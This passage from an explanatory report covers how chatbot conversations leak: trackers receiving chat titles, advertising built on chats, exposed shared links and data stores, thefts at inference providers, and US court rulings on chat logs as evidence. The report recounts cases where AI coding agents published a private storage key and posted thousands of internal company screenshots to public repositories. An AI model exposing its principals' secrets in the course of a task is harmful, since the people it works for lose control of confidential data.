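| Conversation | One question, with recording until the answer ended | Two questions in separate chats, then movement between them |
| What they counted | Any shared data, conversation addresses and identifiers, readable text | Titles and exact prompts |
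| Result | 17 shared data, 15 shared addresses or identifiers, 3 sent readable text through session replay | 21 leaked titles, 9 leaked exact prompts |
| Private modes | Tested on 7 chatbots | Not tested |

The figures 15 and 21 count different things, so they do not show that leaks became more common between the two studies. The results also differ for some sites. In the April study, SeaArt sent conversation text to Clarity, and Claude put a keyword from the pregnancy question in its page title, where Intercom's widget collected it. The later study lists neither among the platforms that leaked text. The sites may have changed in the meantime. The results may also differ because Jazlan and colleagues unpacked compressed traffic and looked for single keywords, while Bekos and colleagues looked for whole titles and prompts.

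Bekos and colleagues also checked whether tracking companies could identify the users whose data they received. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, usually along with a cookie. On eight of the 13, the same company received both the email address and the conversation text. On six of those eight, the company could connect the two because they arrived in one request or carried the same identifier. On the other two, Kimi and PolyBuzz, it would have had to guess the connection, for example from the user's IP address.

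ChatGPT, one of the 13, sent titles to Meta and the email address to Google, so neither company received both by this route. OpenAI has since removed these trackers from ChatGPT, and xAI has removed them from its chatbot Grok. TheLawGPT, a legal service, corrected its settings after the researchers contacted it. Site owners can therefore fix the problem fairly easily, for example by using titles that do not repeat the user's question or by setting session replay to hide the conversation.

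Among the specialised services, AI Lawyer sent both the conversation title and the user's email address to Meta and to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Of the seven health services, the researchers found that only iAsk's companion mode leaked conversation text. It sent Google a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping, along with the user's email address in readable form. The other six also sent data to trackers, but the researchers found no titles or prompts in it. Each group included few services, so the results are better evidence about these particular companies than about health or legal chatbots in general.

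Both teams could see only data leaving the browser, so they could not have detected any that a provider forwarded from its own servers. However, Bekos and colleagues accepted every request for tracking consent and tested only from the eastern United States. A user who refuses cookies, lives under stricter privacy laws or runs a tracker blocker might well send less data.

### What private modes changed

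Seven of the chatbots in the April study had a private or temporary mode: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Qwen and Mistral. When Jazlan and colleagues repeated the pregnancy question in these modes, they found no conversation text, conversation identifiers, names or email addresses going to any outside company. Two of the seven contacted no outside company, and the other five contacted only Datadog, Mapbox or Google.

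This result is encouraging, but the researchers started recording only when the private chat began. On Claude and Mistral, Intercom's widget received the user's name and email address when the ordinary page loaded, so a user who opens a private chat from that page may already have sent them. The private chat would then hide what she asks but not that she uses the site. The result also doesn't cover the worst cases, because none of the three chatbots that sent readable text to Clarity had a private mode to test. The notices users see when they open a private chat mostly cover storage, training and personalisation. Providers do not promise this reduction in tracking, and could presumably reverse it without changing those notices.

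### How providers use conversations to choose advertisements

A chatbot provider already has the conversation, so it can choose an advertisement without showing the advertiser any of it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they can appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, but not on the Plus, Pro, business or education plans, and they do not influence the answers. Advertisers can describe the conversations in which their products might be relevant, but OpenAI does not treat these descriptions as exact keywords. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what the user wants from several messages before an auction decides which advertisement appears.

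Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used chats with Meta AI to select posts and advertisements on its platforms in most regions, so someone who asks about hiking may later see advertisements for hiking boots on Instagram (Meta, 2025). Google states that it does not currently use chats in the Gemini app to show advertisements, according to an automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026). But if a user connects her photos to Google Search through a feature called Personal Intelligence, Search may use some of that data to personalise advertisements, according to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*.

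| Chatbot | What the company uses to choose advertisements | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The current conversation, general location and language; with personalisation on, also past chats, memory and the user's response to earlier advertisements | Turn off personalisation or the use of past chats; delete advertising data; use a temporary chat, which has no advertisements; choose a free version without advertisements but with lower limits |
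| Microsoft Copilot | The latest part of the current conversation; with personalisation on, also chat history, memory and other Microsoft data | Turn off personalisation in Copilot or for the whole Microsoft account |
| Meta AI | Conversations with the chatbot, along with activity on Meta's platforms | Limit topics or block advertisers; leave an account, such as WhatsApp, out of the shared Accounts Center |
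| Gemini app | No chats at present | Avoid connecting personal data to Search, which has its own advertising |

Turning off personalisation in ChatGPT or Copilot does not stop the company from using the current conversation to choose advertisements. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a cheap hotel in Lisbon can still see a hotel advertisement, but should not see one for a pushchair because she mentioned a new baby months earlier. MacRumors (2025) reports that Meta AI users cannot opt out of having their conversations used for advertising, and can prevent it only by avoiding the chatbot. Microsoft does not show personalised advertisements in Copilot to signed-in users under 18, and OpenAI shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors.

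In the European Union, OpenAI must give a legal basis for using the data. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy relies on consent for personalised advertisements, which can draw on earlier chats. For advertisements based on the current chat, location, time of day and device, it relies on the company's "legitimate interest". Under this policy, OpenAI could still use the current chat for advertising if a user refused personalisation. OpenAI's help page says that personalised advertisements are not initially available in the EU.

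### Topics that the rules exclude

Meta does not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to choose advertisements. This list of excluded topics does not mention debt, divorce or a dispute with an employer. If a user told Meta AI that she could not pay her rent, the list would not prevent Meta from treating this as an interest in loans.

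OpenAI's exclusions cover more of these situations. Its *Ad policies* (2026) say that advertisements should not appear in conversations involving mental distress, grief, relationship distress, serious financial hardship, urgent legal trouble, or a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. The daughter who asked about her father's Parkinson's disease would probably not see an advertisement. The nurse might, because her patient is neither a relative nor a friend, and his HIV is incidental to her request about a shift. OpenAI warns that a passing reference does not necessarily exclude a conversation. Its examples are not exhaustive, so its systems could still treat the nurse's chat as sensitive, but the written rule protects people close to the user better than it protects patients and clients.

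These rules have also changed quickly. OpenAI first published them in March 2026, and in April it stopped automatically blocking advertisements from conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes by August, and OpenAI had made three more by late November. In the United States, it now accepts some advertisements for health insurance, medical tests, credit cards, personal loans and lawyers, after checking the advertiser. It bans advertisements for debt settlement and credit repair.

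In its advertising policy and help page, OpenAI rules out placing advertisements next to discussions of personal health, but it does not say whether such a discussion can affect which advertisements the user sees in another chat. When personalisation and memory are on, ChatGPT can use past conversations to choose advertisements. A user who has discussed an illness would therefore be safer turning off the use of past chats than relying on the health exclusion.

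According to OpenAI, advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never the user's name, email address or chats. But a click may still hint at what the user was discussing. If a clinic advertises only in conversations about hearing loss, it can guess why a visitor from ChatGPT has arrived, and it learns who she is if she books an appointment. The guess may be wrong. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports on data in which ads appeared alongside unrelated subjects.

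### The argument that advertising pays for free access

OpenAI defends advertising by saying that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and that keeping the Free and Go plans fast and reliable is expensive. Advertisements help pay for this and let the company offer better features to people who pay little or nothing. This benefits users, especially those who use a chatbot because they cannot afford a therapist.

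The argument justifies some practices better than others. OpenAI still shows advertisements to people who turn off personalisation, so it can earn something from free users without using their past chats. Personalised advertisements presumably earn more, which could pay for more free use. But a site doesn't need to give another company the titles of people's conversations to sell advertisements or count visitors. People who object to advertisements can use a free version of ChatGPT without them, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

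### The suit over disclosure to Meta and Google

A ChatGPT user has sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, claiming that it wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company asked the judge in August to dismiss the case. It argues that she consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, in which it tells users that information about their use, "including their prompts, may be disclosed to third parties".

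OpenAI's promise not to share conversations with advertisers does not necessarily contradict this defence, because "third parties" covers many companies that are not advertisers, and because a company can argue that a user consented without admitting that it disclosed anything. But in May, Bekos and colleagues observed Meta receiving chat titles, which a user who had read only the promise would hardly expect. Their finding makes the allegation more plausible but cannot prove it, since they tested their own accounts and observed the sharing of titles, not the full text of queries.

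A judge may accept clicking on terms as consent, even though most participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study had never read a privacy policy. A user's consent would not cover someone they mention, such as the nurse's patient, though a title without the patient's name would probably not identify him to Meta.

Such cases can also fail for reasons other than consent. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a California federal judge dismissed a suit over Gemini's access to people's emails, chats and video calls because the plaintiffs had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed or what harm they might suffer in future. The judge allowed them to amend their complaint. Traffic recordings like those in the two studies could help future plaintiffs specify the data, but not the harm.

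### Whether the data led to targeting or harm

The two studies show that data about conversations reached advertising companies. The evidence is strong because the researchers found their own questions and titles in the traffic, and because the evidence covers more than one prompt and many sites. The studies do not show what the companies did with the data. Google or Meta might have used a title to choose an advertisement, combined it with other data, or stored it in a report on page visits that nobody examined.

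The providers of ChatGPT and Copilot say that they select some advertisements in these chatbots by the topic of the conversation, and Meta says that it uses chats to choose what people see on its other platforms. These statements do not show that any particular advertisement came from a particular chat. A person who discusses hiking with Meta AI has probably also searched for trails and liked photographs of mountains, and that activity could affect the advertisements they see. Researchers could test whether a conversation title leaked by another chatbot affects advertising by creating pairs of identical accounts, discussing pregnancy in only one account of each pair, and comparing the advertisements that both accounts later see.

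Neither study shows that anyone suffered harm. The researchers used test accounts, so there was no real pregnancy or immigration case to expose. Zhang and colleagues' codebook lists targeted advertising as a risk, and Veitch and colleagues counted it as an autonomy harm. Under that classification, proof of targeting would be enough to show harm. A stricter standard would require evidence of a further injury, such as a user's partner seeing an advertisement for pregnancy tests on a shared computer, or a user taking out an expensive loan because the offer reached her on a bad day.

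## Reported leaks of chats, and the evidence on workplace secrets and fraud

The tracker studies used invented questions, but real people's conversations have also leaked, often in full rather than as just a title or a line of text. Between July and November 2026, shared links to conversations appeared in search engines, one company left its stored chats open to the public, and intruders broke into firms that run models for other companies. Researchers also found a flaw in ChatGPT's website that could have exposed users' private chats.

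### Shared links in search engines

Search engines use crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page. If a user posts a shared link on a forum, a crawler can follow it, and the conversation may then appear when a stranger searches for words in it. The chatbot company can prevent this by adding an instruction to the page that tells search engines not to list it.

In July 2026, Reddit users showed how to find shared Claude conversations through Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* puts the number at at least 200. Some contained CVs with names, contact details and work histories. Others discussed health or contained what looked like transcripts of private exchanges. Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo listed them too. Anthropic then blocked search engines from listing the pages, but people had already saved and circulated many of the conversations.

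Anthropic said that users had made the conversations public themselves, and that the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". This is a fair account of how the links got out, but Anthropic had told users only that "anyone with the link" could view a conversation, without clearly warning them about search engines. A man who posts a link on a small forum to get feedback on his CV has not obviously chosen to show it to everyone who searches for his name. Google replied that website owners control whether their pages appear in search results, which puts much of the responsibility back on Anthropic. Anthropic could also have foreseen the problem, because search engines had listed shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations in 2025.

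The figure of 200 includes only the shared conversations that people found in search results at the time. A patient searcher can find far more, as Mollaeefar and colleagues did with other chatbots. A page removed from Google can still be in an archive.

### Open storage at 302.ai

302.ai gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through one service. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that the company had left a store of files on Microsoft's cloud open to the public. The store held 17.6 million files, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). Images, video and audio made up about 98% of the volume, so the 22.7TB total is a poor measure of how much conversation was exposed.

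Cybernews found more than 144,000 leaked chat logs, which recorded the user's messages, the replies, the time and the model. Some included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which the users had probably typed in themselves. Another 26,000 or so compressed files held summaries of conversations and documents that people had attached. One person can produce hundreds of logs, so these figures do not show how many people the leak affected.

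Some of the logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. A customer asking about an order presumably thought he was writing to the manufacturer. Even if he had turned off training in his own ChatGPT account and had never heard of 302.ai, it held a copy of his messages.

The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews researchers thought the exposure was probably an accident and found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything. But outside researchers can usually see only that files are exposed. Finding out who had opened them earlier would require the owner's access records, if the owner kept any.

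### A flaw in ChatGPT's website

The Claude users had at least created a link. A flaw in the web version of ChatGPT put chats at risk even if their owner had never shared anything. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes the attack, based on an analysis by its discoverers, Parameter Labs:

1. The attacker creates a ChatGPT conversation that includes a chart and a preview of some web code, and makes a shared link to it.
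2. The victim opens the link while logged in to ChatGPT.
3. To draw the chart, the site loads a mathematical keyboard called MathLive, which accepts commands without checking them properly. This lets the attacker's code run as if it were part of ChatGPT's own site.
4. The code copies the victim's private chats to the attacker's server. It can also act in the victim's name.

Parameter Labs reported the flaw on October 18, 2026. OpenAI rated it critical three days later, fixed it on October 26 and paid a $5,000 reward. The finders said their testing had affected no ordinary users because they had attacked only their own accounts. This does not rule out that someone else had discovered the flaw first, and InternetUA does not give the date when the site became vulnerable.

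Users could have done little about the flaw itself, though deleting old chats would have left fewer at risk. The researchers recommend opening unfamiliar shared links in a private browser window without logging in.

### Companies between the user and the model

Many apps with a built-in chatbot do not run the model themselves. A note-taking app might send a user's message to a router, a service that forwards it to a company that can run the chosen model. That company, called an inference provider, runs models on its own servers for other businesses. Each of these companies can read the whole message, but the user may know only the name of the app.

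To test such chains, the security company Dragos sent about two million bait prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and login credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. If anyone tried a key, Dragos would know that someone or something had read the prompt containing it, and which company had received that prompt.

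The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers, in one case since mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys in them within hours. The providers were processing real customers' requests at the same time. Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) reports that Dragos therefore thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

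In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests used a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which the provider should not store a prompt after processing it. The setting limits what an honest company keeps, but it cannot stop an intruder from copying messages as they arrive. Dragos suspects that an intruder did this in the largest breach, because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) notes that this is an interpretation of the pattern, not a confirmed cause.

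Other people read the bait without breaking in, by offering to run models at the lowest price on one marketplace and logging whatever came through. One of them, apparently on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to Dragos's test servers. Some of the traffic had reached the marketplace through a router whose operator had not told customers about this extra step.

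A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. On November 24, the Chinese company MiniMax explained similar behaviour, reported in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). It said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, logged them and opened some automatically. MiniMax said it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third parties. It has deleted the stored links and switched off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed.

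One of Dragos's findings seems harder to explain by automatic scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of its prompts, somebody posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concludes that the person who posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. But a stored copy of the link would have been enough, and a security log like the one MiniMax describes would contain it. The episode proves that somebody kept part of the prompt and that people looked at that part, but not that they read the rest.

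OpenRouter, a large router, responded in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for a particular model), some of them only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to continue testing. Neither company has named the three providers it refers to, and KBY Technologies notes that they may not be the same three.

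Dragos sells security services and benefits when companies worry about security, but its results are more convincing than most vendors' figures. If a stranger uses a key that existed in only one prompt, that is hard to explain innocently, and one of the affected companies has confirmed part of the account. The results apply less to someone who types into ChatGPT directly than to someone whose app buys access through a router, because direct use involves fewer companies. Dragos considers direct use the least exposed option, though it recorded even large American providers returning to open links after a request.

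### Break-ins that companies have described

Together AI, an inference provider, disclosed on November 21 that an outsider had downloaded samples of its customers' prompts, most of them from four days in June and July. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had collected the samples for testing and kept them in a private store. An AI coding agent then published the key to that store along with some code. The company's scans detected the mistake only after the outsider had used the key. Together AI believes the outsider has since deleted the samples. It has hired investigators and now turns on zero retention by default for new accounts.

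Notion makes an app in which companies keep notes and documents, and it used the inference provider Fireworks AI for some of its AI features. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had obtained a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test material. Four days later, Fireworks warned that they might also have real customers' data. Notion says in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that the data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data, and Notion discovered only during the investigation that Fireworks had kept it.

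Notion calls most of the transcripts "unattributable" because they had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. The text could still name people, such as an employee whose manager had pasted in a complaint about her. Notion told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

NEAR AI markets its AI services as confidential. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in the software that ran its models and took the chat history of 18 AI agents and the names and email addresses of about 100 users. On November 8, the intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened the stored conversations from its discontinued private chat service.

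### Exposure, proven access and what goes unreported

Reported "leaks" include both chats that strangers could have read and chats that strangers are known to have taken. Which leaks were reported also depends heavily on who happened to be looking for them.

| Incident | How the problem came to light | Whether anyone took conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude shared links | Reddit users found them | Yes, people saved and circulated many |
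| 302.ai storage | Cybernews found it | No evidence of it |
| ChatGPT flaw | Parameter Labs found it | Only from the finders' test accounts, as far as reported |
| Three unnamed providers | Dragos's bait | Yes, attackers used the stolen keys |
| Together AI | The company's scans found the published key | Yes, an outsider downloaded prompts |
| Notion and Fireworks | Fireworks told Notion | Yes, intruders obtained transcripts |
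| NEAR AI | The company detected an intruder | Yes, the chat history of 18 agents |

Researchers can find an exposed data store or a faulty web page from outside, and they have good reason to publish what they find. A contractor who quietly reads a neighbour's chats, or a thief who copies a database and never advertises it, leaves nothing for them to find. The thefts from the three breached providers show how large the gap between reported and actual leaks might be, because outsiders might not have learned of them without the bait. OpenRouter says that not all the affected providers have made a public statement.

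Reports of leaks can also make the harm look greater than it was. The 302.ai exposure involved 22.7 terabytes, but perhaps nobody except the researchers ever opened the files. Adding up the conversations in all these reports would therefore overstate how many strangers have read and understate how many they could have read. How the conversations got out is more useful to someone deciding what to type. In several cases, they were exposed through a company the user had not chosen or a copy the user had no reason to expect.

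### Workplace secrets

In the best-known workplace case, Samsung employees pasted source code and material from an internal meeting into ChatGPT in spring 2023, shortly after the company had allowed staff in its chip business to use it. In May, Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices. It was concerned that the material was stored on another company's servers, where Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete it.

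More recent leaks have spread workplace material more widely. In one of the Claude conversations that appeared in search results, a user asked Claude to draft a company blog post about a cloud security project, which the company had not yet published. The Notion transcripts came from an app that people use largely for work, and 302.ai's open store included documents that someone had apparently uploaded for private analysis. In these cases, an employee could have harmed the employer by trusting the tool without breaking any rule, since the employer may have bought it.

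Secrets can now also leak without an employee pasting anything. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including billing records, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Zhang and colleagues' typology does not cover such leaks, because it describes what a user asks for and how. An employee who tells an agent to fix a payment page may never see the screenshot of a customer's bill that the agent attaches to its work.

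Governments have dealt with the risk mainly by restricting what staff may enter. Taiwan's guidelines of October 2023 bar staff of its Executive Yuan, the executive branch, from giving generative AI confidential information, personal information or anything not yet cleared for release. Depending on how secret the material is, staff may use closed models on the government's own premises once someone has confirmed that the system is secure. Hong Kong's guide of July 2026 tells officials not to enter classified or personal data into outside AI services. An official who pasted in a citizen's letter to get help with a reply would break either rule, even if the letter went no further. The rules are not evidence of how often staff enter such information.

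Reliable figures on how often employees paste confidential material into chatbots are hard to get. Many of the published ones come from companies that sell software for detecting or blocking such material. These companies can count what employees actually paste, which is better than asking them. But they decide for themselves what counts as confidential, and a high count helps them sell more software. Their data also cover only businesses worried enough to buy the product, so the figures cannot simply be applied to all workplaces.

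Independent surveys may not show how sensitive the shared material is. Malki and colleagues asked British chatbot users about sharing "work content", which could mean anything from a leaflet due to be handed out to a list of staff the company plans to dismiss. A better study would sample real workplace prompts from many employers and have people who know each company's rules judge them, but employers would have to let researchers read material they want to protect.

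### What a fraudster could use

Passwords and software keys are the most useful details in a chat to a thief, who can try them at once and use a program to try thousands. Account numbers and transaction histories usually take more work to exploit. For example, a caller who can quote someone's last three purchases sounds as if he is from her bank, and may persuade her to move her money. A date of birth and a home address, both of which Cybernews found in 302.ai's logs, can help a stranger pass an identity check. A thief could also tell from the cryptocurrency history that one of Zhang and colleagues' users pasted into ChatGPT that its owner was worth targeting.

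There is good evidence that people who steal conversations look for credentials. The outsider who downloaded Together AI's samples searched them for logins to other services and tested the ones they found. Five of these were Dragos's bait, and the company was still checking whether any of the rest were real. The attackers in Dragos's largest breach used the stolen keys to look for more secrets and to try to create accounts for themselves. According to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), Notion later reported that the Fireworks breach had exposed keys to other companies' services.

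Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has described how an attacker used stolen chat records to break into its systems. In a November 2026 update, it said the attacker had copied records of sessions with its coding agent from storage it shared with Fireworks. A small number contained credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used these to get into Cursor's online services and then its internal systems. Finally, the attacker planted a malicious copy of a popular extension in Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 users could have received the copy.

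This was a break-in, not a fraud against someone who had discussed their finances with a chatbot, and none of the reports above identifies anyone who lost money because a conversation leaked. The attackers' motives may partly explain this. Fireworks linked its intruders to a group that makes money by reselling stolen access to language models, and such a group has little use for a stranger's bank statement when it can get a working key.

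Dragos planted links and credentials, so it could detect only people who used them. If a thief had read a customer's real bank statement in the same batch of stolen prompts and telephoned her, Dragos would not have detected it.

Her bank would also struggle to trace the call back to the chat. Suppose she pasted the statement into a budgeting app's chatbot in April, and in September a man phoned, quoted two of her purchases and persuaded her to transfer money. The bank, the shops, her email provider and anyone who had taken a letter from her bin could have held the same details. If an intruder stole the statement from the app's inference provider, the provider may not have noticed, and she may not know that the app used one. Even if the provider later announced a breach, the timing might be a coincidence, since many people receive such calls.

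Dragos avoided this problem by making every secret unique to one prompt. Ordinary users rarely do anything similar, though someone who gave a chatbot an email address she used nowhere else would have a strong clue to the source if a scam arrived there. A bank balance or date of birth is the same wherever she gives it, so if it were misused, she couldn't tell from that which copy the thief had read.

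## Chatbot conversations as evidence in court

Chat logs usually reach court because someone seized or requested them. Police can take them from a phone or computer. In a civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a stage called discovery, and can send a subpoena (a legal demand for records) to an outsider such as OpenAI. American judges only began to rule in 2026 on whether users can refuse.

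### Two protections and how people lose them

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential messages between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit, such as notes on which arguments to make. Neither protects the underlying facts, and an opponent may still get work product if they badly need it and cannot reproduce it.

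Suppose a tenant being sued by her landlord shows a neighbour her lawyer's letter of advice and her own list of arguments. Sharing the confidential letter with an outsider would normally waive its privilege, so she could no longer withhold it. Her list would normally stay protected unless the neighbour was likely to pass it to the landlord, because that protection exists to keep her preparations from her opponent. If a chatbot company counts as an outsider, pasting the letter into a chatbot is riskier than typing out the list.

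### Why prosecutors could read Heppner's conversations

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his defence strategy and possible arguments. His lawyers had not told him to do this. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge had ruled on whether they could use them.

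Judge Jed Rakoff decided that they could. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States v. Heppner* (2026), he gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply:

1. Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the claim.
2. The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected their messages and Claude's replies, used them for training, and might disclose personal data to third parties, including in connection with litigation and without a subpoena.
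3. Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude. Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner wanted to prepare for talking to his lawyers. But they had not directed him to use Claude, which tells users that it cannot give formal legal advice.

Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but that could not make them privileged. His lawyers said he had also typed information from them into the chatbot. Rakoff ruled that doing so had ended any privilege in that information, just as telling anyone else would have. This part of the ruling matters most to ordinary clients, who may paste in a lawyer's letter because they do not understand it.

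The work product claim failed because Rakoff reads the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had prepared the documents by himself. The documents later influenced his lawyers' strategy but did not reveal it.

Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality is open to question. He relied on the written policy and did not discuss whether Heppner had allowed Anthropic to train on his chats. Few users read such policies, and email companies also store messages and sometimes disclose them, yet people routinely email their lawyers in confidence. Unlike those emails, Heppner's messages went only to Claude and not to a lawyer. Even if Rakoff was wrong about confidentiality, his first reason would still have been enough to reject the claim.

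### Rulings that protected similar material

On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision, Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan protected a woman's use of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco in an employment dispute without a lawyer, and the company wanted everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti refused the request, writing that it was late and barely relevant, and that the work product doctrine covered the material anyway. He described chatbots as "tools, not persons", so using one did not entitle Gilbarco to her notes.

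Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado gave a fuller argument in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), another employment case in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. She accepted that the companies behind popular chatbots collect users' data for training. But she wrote that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that people with Gmail accounts have not given up all confidentiality. She added that chatbots simulate empathy and invite people to confide in them, which makes it reasonable to expect some privacy. An opponent was also very unlikely to obtain the chats without legal process. The opponent in this case was using legal process, but an opponent would also need it to get a notebook from a drawer, and the doctrine can protect the notebook.

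In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), in the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, the plaintiffs in a business dispute subpoenaed OpenAI directly. They wanted the prompts, uploads and answers behind the court filings of John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, and any conversation that mentioned the plaintiffs. Justice Rhonda Fischer found Braswell's reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and cancelled the subpoena.

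The Texas case is the closest to Heppner's, because the party had lawyers. It concerned the buyout of a car dealership (Martínez, *Texas Judge Shields Some ChatGPT Chats As Work Product*, 2026). Kris Tate had used ChatGPT to work through the dispute, and Tate Group Automotive refused to hand over the conversations. Judge Grant Dorfman read them privately and ruled on June 3 that the work-product doctrine could cover a non-lawyer's chats, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He rejected Rakoff's reasoning and held that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection. But he ordered the company to hand over some pages that were not work product and to disclose which case documents it had shared with ChatGPT.

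| Case | Type of case | Did the user have a lawyer? | Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Criminal | Yes, but the lawyers had not directed the use | Claude | Prosecutors could read the conversations |
| *Warner* | Civil, employment | No | ChatGPT | Protected |
| *Morgan* | Civil, employment | No | Not named | Protected, but the plaintiff had to name any tool he had used for confidential documents |
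| *Tate* | Civil, business | Yes | ChatGPT | Mostly protected |
| *Assini* | Civil, business | No | ChatGPT | OpenAI did not have to provide records |

### Which facts made the difference

Lawyers have paid most attention to who directed the chatbot's use. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have resembled a professional acting as a lawyer's agent, whose communications attorney-client privilege can cover. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats this as an invitation to lawyers. The invitation is tentative, because an agent's communications must still be confidential, and Rakoff had just found that Anthropic's terms prevented confidentiality.

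In Texas, the lawyers' direction mattered less because the state's work product rule covers material prepared "by or for a party". Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations*, which quotes the rule, reports that Dorfman considered it broader than a federal standard requiring a lawyer's direction. But as Braswell pointed out, the federal rule for civil cases also covers what a party prepares. That rule did not apply to Heppner because his case was criminal.

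The terms of service seem to have mattered less than some commentary suggests. National Law Review argues that *Heppner* depended on consumer privacy terms and the lack of a lawyer's direction, and that changing either would change the analysis. Better terms would have answered Rakoff's second objection, but Claude would still not have been a lawyer, and Rakoff rejected the work product claim for reasons unrelated to the terms. Braswell protected a user's preparation despite assuming terms much like those that counted against Heppner.

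Heppner had lawyers but got less protection than Warner, who had none. Braswell argues that people who represent themselves are both party and advocate, so their notes are the advocate's notes. That explains *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini* but not *Tate*. The type of case and the wording of the rule fit all five results better, but only one of the five is a criminal case, so nobody can tell which of Heppner's circumstances another judge would find decisive.

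Foley describes the federal courts as split over whether using a chatbot waives work product protection. But Rakoff discussed waiver only for attorney-client privilege. He did not address whether Heppner had waived work product protection, because he thought the documents had never qualified for it.

These rulings also help only people who are preparing for a legal dispute. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a drinking problem years before a custody case is not preparing for litigation, so the work-product doctrine would not protect the conversation. Nor would it protect most of the medical, financial and personal disclosures that Zhang and colleagues found. The attorney in their sample, who used a client's details to draft an opening statement, would have a better claim than Heppner because the doctrine is meant to protect lawyers' preparation.

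### Confidential documents belonging to the other side

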